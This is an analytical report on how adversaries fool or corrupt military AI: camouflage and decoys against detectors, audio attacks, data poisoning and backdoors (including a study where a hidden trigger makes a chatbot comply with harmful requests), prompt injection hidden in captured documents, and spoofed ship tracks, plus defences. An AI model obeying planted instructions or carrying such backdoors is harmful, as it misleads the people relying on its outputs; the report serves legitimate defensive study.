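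After the team retrained the detector on pictures that included the reflectors, its score returned to 56. The bright spot also shows the radar's operator where to point a camera, and simple software can find it without AI. The team thought that large reflectors could blot out a whole scene, but did not test this. An enemy could also transmit false echoes, which would mislead a human analyst as much as the software. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI adds no practical weakness to imaging radar beyond those it already has. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests on computer simulation with one small reflector, not on field tests.

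### Voices on the radio

The third kind of sensor in the RAND scenario picks up enemy radio traffic, and AI identifies the speaker and transcribes what he says. The team used clips of Mandarin from 100 speakers to compare a calculated attack, which adds static too faint for people to notice, with three crude ways of degrading a recording.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
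|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated static | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Fewer sound samples per second | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by 10 per cent did serious damage, though a listener would not hear the difference. The comparison somewhat understates the strength of the calculated attack, which its inventors designed to fool transcription. It was formidable in that role. The team made a recording of "we plan on retreating" that the software transcribed as "continue forward". Crude changes are also easier to detect. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the recordings by their statistical properties, the crude changes formed separate groups, but the calculated one was much harder to distinguish.

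But the calculated attack failed when the team played the sound into a microphone and sent it over a radio link, because background noise destroyed its effect. In a test with another radio, even the unaltered clips arrived with too much static for the software to transcribe. Bad reception alone would therefore make the system malfunction, and an enemy who speaks unclearly over a poor radio may be as well protected as one who has studied the model.

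FAKEBOB, a newer attack on speaker recognition, requires no knowledge of the target system's internal workings and succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of tests in which the audio was played through a loudspeaker. Such tests typically take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless thought audio attacks might be approaching military usefulness, but they did not say the same of patches.

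### Combining the sensors

Sensor fusion should make hiding harder, because the enemy has to deceive several sensors at once and a printed patch does not change a radar echo or a radio signal. Zhang and colleagues considered fusion a strong countermeasure, but they reasoned from a road accident and did not build a fused system and attack it.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the 5.6 seconds before the collision, the software changed its label for her at least six times. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. The camera detected her only two seconds before the collision.

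A simple form of fusion takes a majority vote of the sensors. The RAND team read the accident report as showing that two of the three sensor systems had failed to identify the woman correctly, so a vote would have failed too. Extra sensors help only to the extent that they do not fail at the same time, and someone pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk was an unusual case for more than one sensor.

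Zhang and colleagues recommend a fused system that keeps a record of each object and attaches every new detection to it, even when the label changes. Uber later changed its software along these lines, and the accident investigators reported that the new version would have avoided the collision. The case also shows commanders that the number of sensors is a poor guide to how well the software combines their data. Making a detector's label flicker between "truck" and "building" may be enough for an enemy to cause harm if the software starts a new record each time.

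### How far the sceptical conclusion reaches

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects are less dangerous to the US military than academic research implies. Such attacks are possible in theory, but most require too much knowledge or a patch too big to carry, and cheaper methods often achieve the same result. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples.

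This argument is persuasive for the case studied, in which a distant aircraft searches for an object whose owner wants to hide it. But much of the fighting in Ukraine involves small drones that fly low and finish their flight at the target. As such a drone closes in, a pattern that was blurred from a distance becomes sharp, and the objection about scale no longer applies. The patch would then need to work only in the last seconds, although by then an operator may already have chosen the target.

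The conclusion does not cover decoys. Anything that looks enough like a missile launcher to deceive a person may also deceive a detector, so a decoy doesn't need a calculated pattern. The enemy can choose where to place it and leave it there for weeks, which removes the problem of mobility. In the RAND scenario, a person checks each detection, so every decoy that fools the software takes up the checkers' time even if they recognise it. The study mentions this danger but leaves it for later work.

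### Disguises that need no calculation

Paul Scharre tells the best-known story of an improvised disguise in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a robot that could detect people, and Marines spent several days walking around it so that engineers could improve its software. Then the engineers put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled along under a cardboard box, and one held up branches from a fir tree and walked like a tree.

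Scharre heard the story from Phil Root, a DARPA official. It concerns one prototype on one day, and the Marines had the advantage of knowing how it was trained. Without access to its weights or any mathematics, they correctly guessed that a detector trained on people walking would miss people who moved or looked different, and so they deliberately created a distribution shift. A human sentry would have caught most of the Marines.

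Russian troops may be trying something similar with paint. In June 2026 RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reported on photographs of Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes. The photographs appeared while Ukrainian drones were attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Some of these drones were American-made Hornets. The operator of a Hornet reportedly picks an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then carries out the final attack on its own.

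The photographs show that the stripes exist, but outside experts have inferred their purpose. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training data would certainly affect the detector's performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin also thought the paint might be more effective than many people realise. Neither cited a test on a Ukrainian drone. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, said his side was continuously adapting to new Russian camouflage but would not discuss specifics.

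How much the stripes could help depends on whether a person or software examines the image. Brave1's spokesman said that a human authorises every strike, and Humphreys noted that a person can easily see through the disguise. On a road that soldiers share with civilians, the stripes may even show an operator which truck belongs to the army. If they work, they probably do so by preventing the software from flagging the truck, so that an operator watching several drones never looks at it closely.

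The evidence is stronger for the tyres that Russian crews laid on the wings of parked aircraft. Photographs of them appeared in 2023. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She was in a position to know of tests, but she gave no figures and did not say which models had trouble or whether the tyres had ever saved an aircraft. RFE/RL suggests that the tyres could confuse long-range missiles that recognise their targets on the tarmac.

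### Dummies, silhouettes and decoy drones

Armies used decoys long before they used AI, so a decoy on a battlefield doesn't prove that anyone meant to fool a machine. *Rusi smislili novu taktiku*, an article in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, describes video from 2024 of uniformed mannequins among tyres in a wood, one with a rocket launcher. Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at the British institute Chatham House, thought the mannequins were meant to make human drone operators doubt their targets.

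Two years later, Ukrainian sources gave a different explanation for similar mannequins. In November 2026 the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ published a twelve-second video that it said showed fake Russian positions along roads in occupied territory. The channel suspected that they were meant to fool drones that recognise targets on their own, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*, from the Ukrainian agency UNN, describes photographs of pickup trucks with uniformed dummies and mock machine guns, which imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. UNN says the decoys are likely meant to fool AI, but that there is no reliable data on whether the tactic works.

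The dummies might well serve both purposes, because a crew that expects machine guns may keep its drone away whether a person or a program spotted the dummies.

Painted silhouettes are equally ambiguous evidence. Satellite pictures from 2023 show a Tu-95MS bomber painted on the surface of a Russian air base, according to Večernji list, and RFE/RL also reports painted outlines of submarines. They are apparently meant to divert missiles to empty concrete. A flat painting could fool software that matches shapes from directly above, but it has no height and casts no shadow, so a view from the side or a thermal camera should expose it. Neither outlet reports a missile hitting one.

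Ukrainian sources have claimed success with solid replicas. The steel company Metinvest said in August 2023 that it had delivered 250 dummy guns and radars. In 2024 Mykola Oleshchuk, then commander of Ukraine's air force, said that Russian missiles had hit dummy Patriot air-defence systems and aircraft. Berliner Zeitung reported both statements. If Oleshchuk was right, the replicas deceived whoever or whatever selected the targets, but no public evidence indicates that a machine selected them.

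Decoy drones have the clearest effect. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) explains that Russia has mixed unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones into its attacks on Ukraine since 2024. Both carry a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make a cheap foam or wooden drone resemble an armed one. According to press reports, these decoys have made up about half of some attacks. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. This difference gave Ukraine a strong reason to develop cheaper interceptors, including a drone that costs $2,500.

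These decoys exploit the physics of radar and the defender's fear of letting a real weapon through, so they would work even if people made every decision. Maurin argues that deception should now also target the automated chain that collects sensor data, classifies objects and passes on the results. He calls the effect on automated classifiers a "proposal, not an observed result".

Maurin did observe a human reaction. In January 2025, from a command post at Pokrovsk, he made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench whose status his unit didn't know. Two minutes later a drone filmed two soldiers coming out to check the trench, which told the unit that the Russians held it. He has since founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. His caution about the evidence makes the article more credible.

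### The war on Iran

The American war on Iran is the most likely place to find decoys that fooled AI, because US forces used Maven to choose targets there at great speed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. Among so many, a few convincing decoys could easily have been mistaken for real targets.

The best-known case is a video that the Israeli military posted on 4 March 2026, which appears to show a missile hitting an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. Viewers pointed out that the aircraft looked the same after the explosion as before and concluded that it was a painting. Others replied that the infrared film showed cool shadows, which would be very hard to fake with paint. The Israeli military had not responded when NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Painted Iran Helicopter?* (2026) went online. Even if the helicopter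 was a painting, the film does not show whether software, an analyst or a pilot mistook it for a real one.

Iranian state broadcaster Press TV argues more broadly in *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), using strike footage, that American aircraft were hitting empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys by July. Press TV speaks for one side in the war and has an interest in presenting the strikes as futile, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

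The firmest evidence concerns American decoys. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, report that wreckage shows US forces have been using the ADM-160, a small air-launched missile that imitates an aircraft on radar. The decoys target Iran's air defences, but the wreckage does not show that those defences used AI.

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed. But a spoofed model also runs as programmed, so their account doesn't show whether the systems were deceived. To answer that, the Pentagon would have to compare Maven's detections with what investigators later found on the ground and publish the result.

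### Repainting and retraining

A disguise loses its value when the other side learns to recognise it. Humphreys told RFE/RL that engineers would have to retrain a detector on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the paint and start the cycle again. The Russians may already be changing the paint, as later photographs show a truck with black and white swirls instead of stripes.

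The radar experiment shows how completely retraining can undo a known trick. Zhang and colleagues thought an attack might work only once if its victim noticed it. They compared this to the contest over radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and the advantage went to whoever reacted faster. They estimated that engineers would need days to weeks to develop new software and only hours to install it, while training the troops would take weeks. They could not estimate how long it would take to notice the attack, which depends on luck and on how often people check.

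Analysts can more easily notice that the software was fooled by a decoy than that it missed a hidden vehicle. Photographs taken the day after a strike on a decoy show splintered wood, and engineers can add them to the training data. When the software misses a painted truck, nothing appears on the screen for anyone to investigate. The truck's owner may be able to use the same paint for months unless analysts regularly search footage in which the software found nothing, which is the tedious work that armies bought the software to avoid.

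Retraining has another drawback. De Cubber told RFE/RL that a detector trained on military buses should not label school buses as military, so engineers have to keep its categories narrow. But repainting a vehicle can easily take it outside a narrow category. Each new disguise that engineers add to the training data widens the category, and a detector that can label a truck as military whatever its colour or pattern has fewer ways to tell military trucks from civilian ones on the same road.

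## How can an adversary corrupt the data and text a system relies on?

A decoy has to be placed where a drone will see it, but an adversary can also mislead a system remotely by planting false material in the data a model learns from or in the reports and documents it reads later. The adversary doesn't need to break in if the system draws on sources that outsiders can add to, such as websites and ship-tracking networks.

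### Where false material can enter

An adversary can plant false material in a system's training data before a force switches the system on. Language models learn from text that companies gather from the public web. The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) lists public datasets, Wikipedia and the workers who label training examples among the weak points.

Military image models learn largely from footage that the force collects itself. Outsiders cannot easily tamper with the files, but the enemy has some control over what the camera records. Bharat Patel, who worked on Project Maven, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Data is the Hard Part* that much of the early footage contained no relevant targets. The models performed poorly in operations, and the team learned that it had to keep collecting new data. In a war, new footage comes from the battlefield. If an analyst mistakes a decoy for a launcher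 and labels it as one, the next version of the model learns the same mistake.

A force can also buy a corrupted model. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) divides the supply chain into seven components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, model weights, and two kinds of software that connect a model to other programs. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warns that an adversary's influence may already shape a model's answers about topics such as the South China Sea. Tools that detect fake images would not detect this influence, because the model's answers are ordinary text.

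The US Army's software chief, Jennifer Swanson, told Breaking Defense (2024) that any commercial language model learning from the internet was "poisoned today". She wanted to train a model on verified military data inside a secure network. The Pentagon has since given its staff commercial chatbots through GenAI.mil, so the Pentagon depends partly on how carefully the companies choose their training text.

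Once a system is in use, an adversary can insert false material into live feeds, such as ship positions and intercepted radio traffic, or into documents that a chatbot reads. Staff can delete a false document and ask the chatbot again, because the document doesn't change the model. Corrupted training data do change the model's weights, so engineers may have to retrain it.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

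Data poisoning means planting false or crafted material in the data a model learns from. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) suggests that poisoning could make software misread terrain, mistake friendly forces for enemies or give critical supplies a low priority. Tests will probably reveal poisoning that makes a model worse at its ordinary work. A backdoor is harder to find because this hidden behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

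An adversary could slip 100 pictures of missile launchers into a training set, each showing a launcher with a yellow square on its roof and labelled "bus". The model would still learn to recognise launchers from the thousands of correctly labelled pictures, but it would also learn that a yellow square means "bus". The adversary could then paint yellow squares on its real launchers when it needs to hide them.

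The arithmetic of training suggests why so few pictures might be enough. In the simple model described earlier, the rate at which the error changes with a weight *w* is:

∂*L*/∂*w* = (*p* − *y*) × *x*

Here *p* is the model's confidence that the picture shows a launcher, *y* is 1 if the label is "launcher" and 0 otherwise, and *x* is the input that the weight multiplies. Suppose that one input is 1 when a yellow square is present and 0 otherwise. In a clean picture *x* is 0, so the rate is 0 and the weight stays where the poisoned pictures put it, no matter how many clean pictures follow. Neural networks, however, use the same weights for many purposes, so training on clean examples can remove a backdoor, though perhaps slowly.

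Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because they use ordinary pictures. If none of the 10,000 test pictures contains a yellow square, the model can score 95 per cent with or without the backdoor. The result can be even more misleading if the test pictures come from the same poisoned collection, because some may show yellow squares with the false label, and the test will then count the backdoor's answer as correct.

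Testers who suspect a backdoor still have to find the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about four years. The testers would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when they saw it. In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) make the general point that operators may know what engineers meant a system to learn but cannot be sure what it has learned. INSS warns that poisoning could stay dormant until a crisis, which would let an adversary prepare an attack years in advance.

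### How few documents are enough

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents in a language model's training text matters much more than their share of it (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make large models safer because they learn from more text.

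The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each document started normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterwards. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the standard amount of text, and they ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

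They scored the output by its perplexity, a measure that rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-weight model. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of the largest training set, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

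Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers trained a finished chatbot further to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate. Without the trigger, the chatbot still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard ability tests as a chatbot without the backdoor. This is direct evidence that a model can pass its usual tests with a backdoor in place.

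The study doesn't show that 250 documents could corrupt the chatbots on GenAI.mil, because the researchers trained no model above 13 billion weights and leading commercial models are probably far larger. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* goes too far when it says that this number is enough for a model of any size. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour. An enemy would want something subtler, such as summaries that leave out one unit, and nobody knows how many documents that would take.

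Companies also train a model further after it has learned from the web, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive this extra training. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

The attacker must also get his documents into the training set, but this may be the easier part. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 per cent of a typical training set. The second figure is about 1,700 times the 250 documents' share of the largest model's training text.

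The closest public case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov cites a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that described the network's coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. Later research found that popular chatbots cited its sites. But a chatbot that searches the web can find these pages while answering a question, so a citation does not prove that the network changed any model's training.

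There is no publicly confirmed wartime case of an adversary poisoning a military model or planting a backdoor in one, but a successful attacker would have good reason to keep it secret. The Lieber Institute article argues that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' training data, and warns that the country is particularly vulnerable to the same attack because it relies on open, commercial and foreign datasets.

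### Instructions hidden in documents

In prompt injection, an adversary writes an instruction into a document, web page or email that a language model may later read. This requires no access to the model's training. Suppose a staff officer asks a chatbot to summarise 40 captured documents, and one of them contains an instruction for any AI reading it not to mention a certain bridge. If the model follows the instruction, the officer gets a fluent summary with no sign that anything is missing. An AI agent could do more harm, because it can also send or delete files.

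In ordinary software, a programmer can keep instructions and data apart. For example, he can make a database store whatever a visitor types into a form without ever running it as a command. A language model receives the operator's rules, the officer's request and the captured documents as one sequence of tokens, and calculates:

*P*(next token | rules, request, documents)

The rules, the officer's request and the documents can all affect the model's output. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to prioritize the rules, but this is only a learned tendency. Developers can't simply make the model ignore the documents, because the officer wants a summary of them and sometimes wants the model to follow instructions in them, such as the directions on a form.

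Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that, for this reason, developers may never fully solve the problem within the model, according to the blog SuperAlign. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Attackers are also getting better. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the testing company Gray Swan, describes long passages that look like computer code and that models mistake for genuine instructions.

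### How often prompt injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models working as agents. About 3 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The rate was 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model. Some strategies worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so text attacks, like image attacks, can transfer from one model to another.

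Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It also helped Anthropic and two government institutes build a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which TechFeed describes. Anthropic used this benchmark for the Claude figures below. The other figures come from Gray Swan's tracker, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

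| Model | Developer | At least one success within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

Moonshot and Nvidia publish the weights of their models, so anyone can run them. This appeals to armed forces that want a chatbot on a closed network, but they would have to add their own protection. Gray Swan works with developers, including Nvidia, but it says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings.

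An attacker can usually try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance *q* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. Single attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, so the formula gives 3.0 per cent for 15 attempts. The measured rate was only 2.0 per cent, probably because attacks almost never succeed in some scenarios and succeed much more often in others.

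How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on the task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding task. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, one attempt in six succeeded, and 78.6 per cent of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the latter figure only to 57.1 per cent.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show a similar gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.05 per cent for attacks typed into the chat and 3.77 per cent for instructions hidden in outside content. A staff chatbot that reads captured documents is exposed to hidden instructions.

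Newer models resist prompt injection better. Claude Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results for Opus 5.5 on every prompt-injection test. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. An enemy can also plant text with little effort. If his attacks work 0.2 per cent of the time, he can expect two successes when the model reads 1,000 of his documents.

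Developers ran these tests on civilian tasks, and an adaptive adversary would look for attacks the tests did not include. There is no publicly confirmed wartime case of prompt injection against a military system.

### False positions on the map

Many ships broadcast their name, position, course and speed over the Automatic Identification System (AIS) so that other ships can avoid them. Websites collect these signals and publish the ships' tracks. The basic system doesn't check who sent a message, so an adversary can broadcast a position for a ship that isn't there. He can also use counterfeit satellite-navigation signals to shift a real ship's apparent position, which the ship's own AIS transmitter then broadcasts under the ship's true name.

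Software that merges sources can turn this broadcast into a premise for everything that follows. Suppose radar places a ship at point 0 with a typical error of 100 metres. A false AIS message places it at 1,000 metres, with a claimed error of 10 metres. A standard method gives each report a weight of one divided by the square of its error:

merged position = (0/100² + 1,000/10²) ÷ (1/100² + 1/10²) ≈ 990 metres

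The false message gets 100 times the weight of the radar because its stated accuracy is ten times better. Carefully designed software would reject a message that differed too much from the radar, but it might then show the real ship as unidentified, alongside a named ship that does not exist.

The next program in the chain receives the ship's position, but perhaps not the disagreement behind it. That program might flag the ship for entering closed waters, and a planning tool might propose sending a patrol. A chatbot could then summarise this without mentioning AIS. Every step after the first could be correct given its input.

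Militaries and their opponents already combine such data. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* describes an Iran-linked user who had Claude compile satellite images, ship and aircraft tracks, and captions from military photographs to find US naval forces and develop recommendations for targeting them. Anthropic banned the account. The US Navy could have misled this user with false tracks, as Iran could mislead Maven, but CBS News does not report that anyone tried.

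There is no publicly confirmed wartime case of false tracking or navigation signals leading a military AI system to a wrong target or assessment. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because an attack can look like an ordinary malfunction, as RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* points out.

### Do more sources make a system safer?

Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, a Lawfare article that Homeland Security News Wire reprinted in part, argue that the data that make a system useful also expose it to attack. Decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which gives armed forces a reason to combine their own sensor data and secret reports with commercial and public information. An adversary who cannot reach a military satellite may be able to forge a document or image that enters the system through public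 data. AI also makes such forgeries easier to produce. Their main example, the false report about a Chinese ship mentioned earlier, involved no known adversary, so it is evidence that a system using mixed sources can make a serious error, but not that an enemy has exploited such a system.

Supporters of open data say armed forces need it. The Cipher Brief's *From Secrets to Sensors* argues that intelligence agencies should look for threats in public data first, because commanders need a complete picture in real time. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations, has described merging thousands of sources into a picture that updates by the minute. In InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), he credits AI analysis, along with intelligence and cyber support, with helping to rescue a downed F-15 pilot in April 2026.

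More sources also allow cross-checking. If an AIS message puts a ship in one place and a satellite image shows empty water there, an analyst has a reason to doubt the message. If three sources each give a false report 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be false together only 0.1 per cent of the time. A force that uses only secret sources gives up some of these checks, and an enemy can deceive secret sensors too.

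But the calculation fails if the sources share an origin. Ten websites may repeat one forged report, and software that counts them as ten independent sources will rate the forgery as more credible. INSS warns that analysts and AI systems both rely on Wikipedia, scientific papers and open datasets, so both may be using the same corrupted material, in which case a human check would confirm the error.

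Cross-checking is also much less effective against prompt injection. Other reports of the same ship can expose a false position, but one hidden instruction may be enough to change a whole summary. If each of 50 documents had an independent 1 per cent chance of containing an instruction that worked, the chance that at least one did would be 39 per cent. The presence of clean documents in the same batch would not lower that chance.

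Bresnick and Probasco are right that each added source gives an adversary another way to attack the system. Additional sources help mainly against false facts that independent sources can contradict. To catch these contradictions, analysts need to see where each item came from and which sources disagree. If a system shows them only a merged position or a finished summary, they cannot check it.

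## Can a system be hardened against an adversary who adapts?

Retraining a detector on a known disguise, or checking a ship's reported position against radar, protects a system from attacks the defender has already thought of. An adaptive adversary studies the defence and looks for an attack it doesn't cover. Engineers can make this search longer and harder in several ways, but in most published tests the adversary has still found an attack that works.

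### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training makes the attack part of training. The engineer looks for the weights *w* that solve this problem:

minimise over *w* the average of [ the largest *L*(*w*, *x* + δ, *y*) over all allowed δ ]

Here *x* is a training picture, *y* its correct label, *L* the loss, and δ a change to the picture. Typically, δ may change each pixel by at most ε. In the formula, the engineer picks weights that keep the loss low even when the attacker picks the allowed δ that raises it most.

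For each picture, the computer keeps the weights fixed and searches for the worst change, usually by repeating the one-step attack with smaller steps. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. If the search takes ten steps, each picture needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes about eleven times as much computing.

Training a model to resist attacks means searching for new attacks as its weights change. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that training on ready-made or weak attacks quickly fails against adaptive ones. Only training that repeats the search has given image models meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in training. A detector hardened against faint changes to an image may still miss a truck with a bold pattern on its roof.

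Hardening also tends to cost accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the simple truck model shows why. Let μ be the average amount by which one point's brightness favours the correct answer. An attacker can push that point the wrong way by ε, so in the worst case it contributes, on average:

|*w*| × (μ − ε)

If μ is smaller than ε, the point does more harm than good, and adversarial training shrinks its weight towards zero. But many such points together can hold a lot of information. Suppose a faint grain covers 10,000 points, with μ = 0.005 at each and random variation of about 0.25. The sum across all the points averages 50 in favour of the right answer, with a typical variation of 25, which is enough to identify about 98 per cent of pictures correctly. An attacker with an ε of 0.01 shifts that average from 50 to −50, and accuracy falls to about 2 per cent.

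A hardened model would have to ignore the grain and use a feature that is harder to alter, such as the truck's outline. If the outline identifies 90 per cent of pictures, the hardened model is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not anyone attacks it. With these invented numbers, hardening improves overall accuracy only if the enemy alters more than about 8 per cent of the pictures the model sees. A force that hardens its detectors in peacetime therefore accepts more ordinary mistakes in exchange for protection it may need later.

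### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger attack doesn't exist. Randomised smoothing does offer one, within limits. The computer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every point of each copy, has the model label them all, and reports the most common label. If *p*A is the share of copies that get the winning label and *p*B the share that get the runner-up, no change smaller than *R* can alter the reported label:

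*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

σ is the strength of the noise, on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.25, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, *R* is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every point.

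The proof depends on how far an attacker can move the cloud of noisy copies. A change of 0.32 shifts the whole cloud by 0.32/0.25, or 1.28 standard deviations. The two clouds still overlap so much that the shift can lower the winner's position and raise the runner-up's by at most 1.28 each. At worst, both end up at 0, a tie, and any smaller change leaves the winner ahead. This holds for every attack below that size, including those nobody has invented yet, which is what a defender wants against an adversary who adapts.

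The guarantee is small, though, and takes a lot of computing. Noise of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Stronger noise would raise *R* if the shares stayed the same, but it also hides more of the picture, so the model gives the same label less often. With noise of 0.25, *R* drops to 0.06 when the shares are 60 and 40 per cent. The computer must also estimate the shares by sampling. Even if 100 copies all get the same label, an engineer who wants 99.9 per cent confidence can only conclude that the true share is above 93 per cent. For video at 30 frames a second, testing 100 copies of each frame means running the model 3,000 times a second.

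Paint changes a picture far more than such a certificate covers. A change of 0.32 spread evenly over a picture of 10,000 points alters each point by 0.0032, less than one level of brightness. A painted panel that fills 20 by 20 points and alters each by half the brightness range produces a change of √400 × 0.5, or 10, about 31 times the certified limit. When the drone comes closer and the panel fills 80 by 80 points, the change grows to 40. A guarantee against paint would have to cover large changes within a limited area, which requires a different calculation.

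A photo of a decoy isn't an altered version of another photo, so there is no original to measure a change against. The certificate also guarantees only that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct. If the model labels a wooden decoy "launcher" in 90 per cent of the noisy copies, that wrong answer gets the same certificate of 0.32.

### How much does sensor fusion add?

The RAND researchers recommended sensor fusion without testing it against an attacker. The arithmetic is attractive as long as nobody is attacking. Suppose three sensors each give a wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and the system takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong if two or three sensors are wrong:

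3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

Three mediocre sensors together give a wrong answer only 0.7 per cent of the time, about a seventh as often as one sensor alone. An adversary changes this calculation by making sensors of its choice fail.

| Sensors the adversary fools | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| One | 9.8% |
| Two, with the same false answer | 100% |

If an adversary fools one of the three sensors, the vote is wrong whenever either of the other two makes an ordinary mistake. This happens 9.8 per cent of the time, nearly twice the error rate of a single sensor that hasn't been fooled. If the adversary fools two sensors, the vote is always wrong.

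Changing the voting rule makes one kind of deception harder and another easier. If a system with three sensors reports a target whenever any one of them detects it, an enemy must fool all three to hide but only one to make a decoy work. If all three must agree, a decoy has to fool every sensor, but an enemy can hide by fooling just one.

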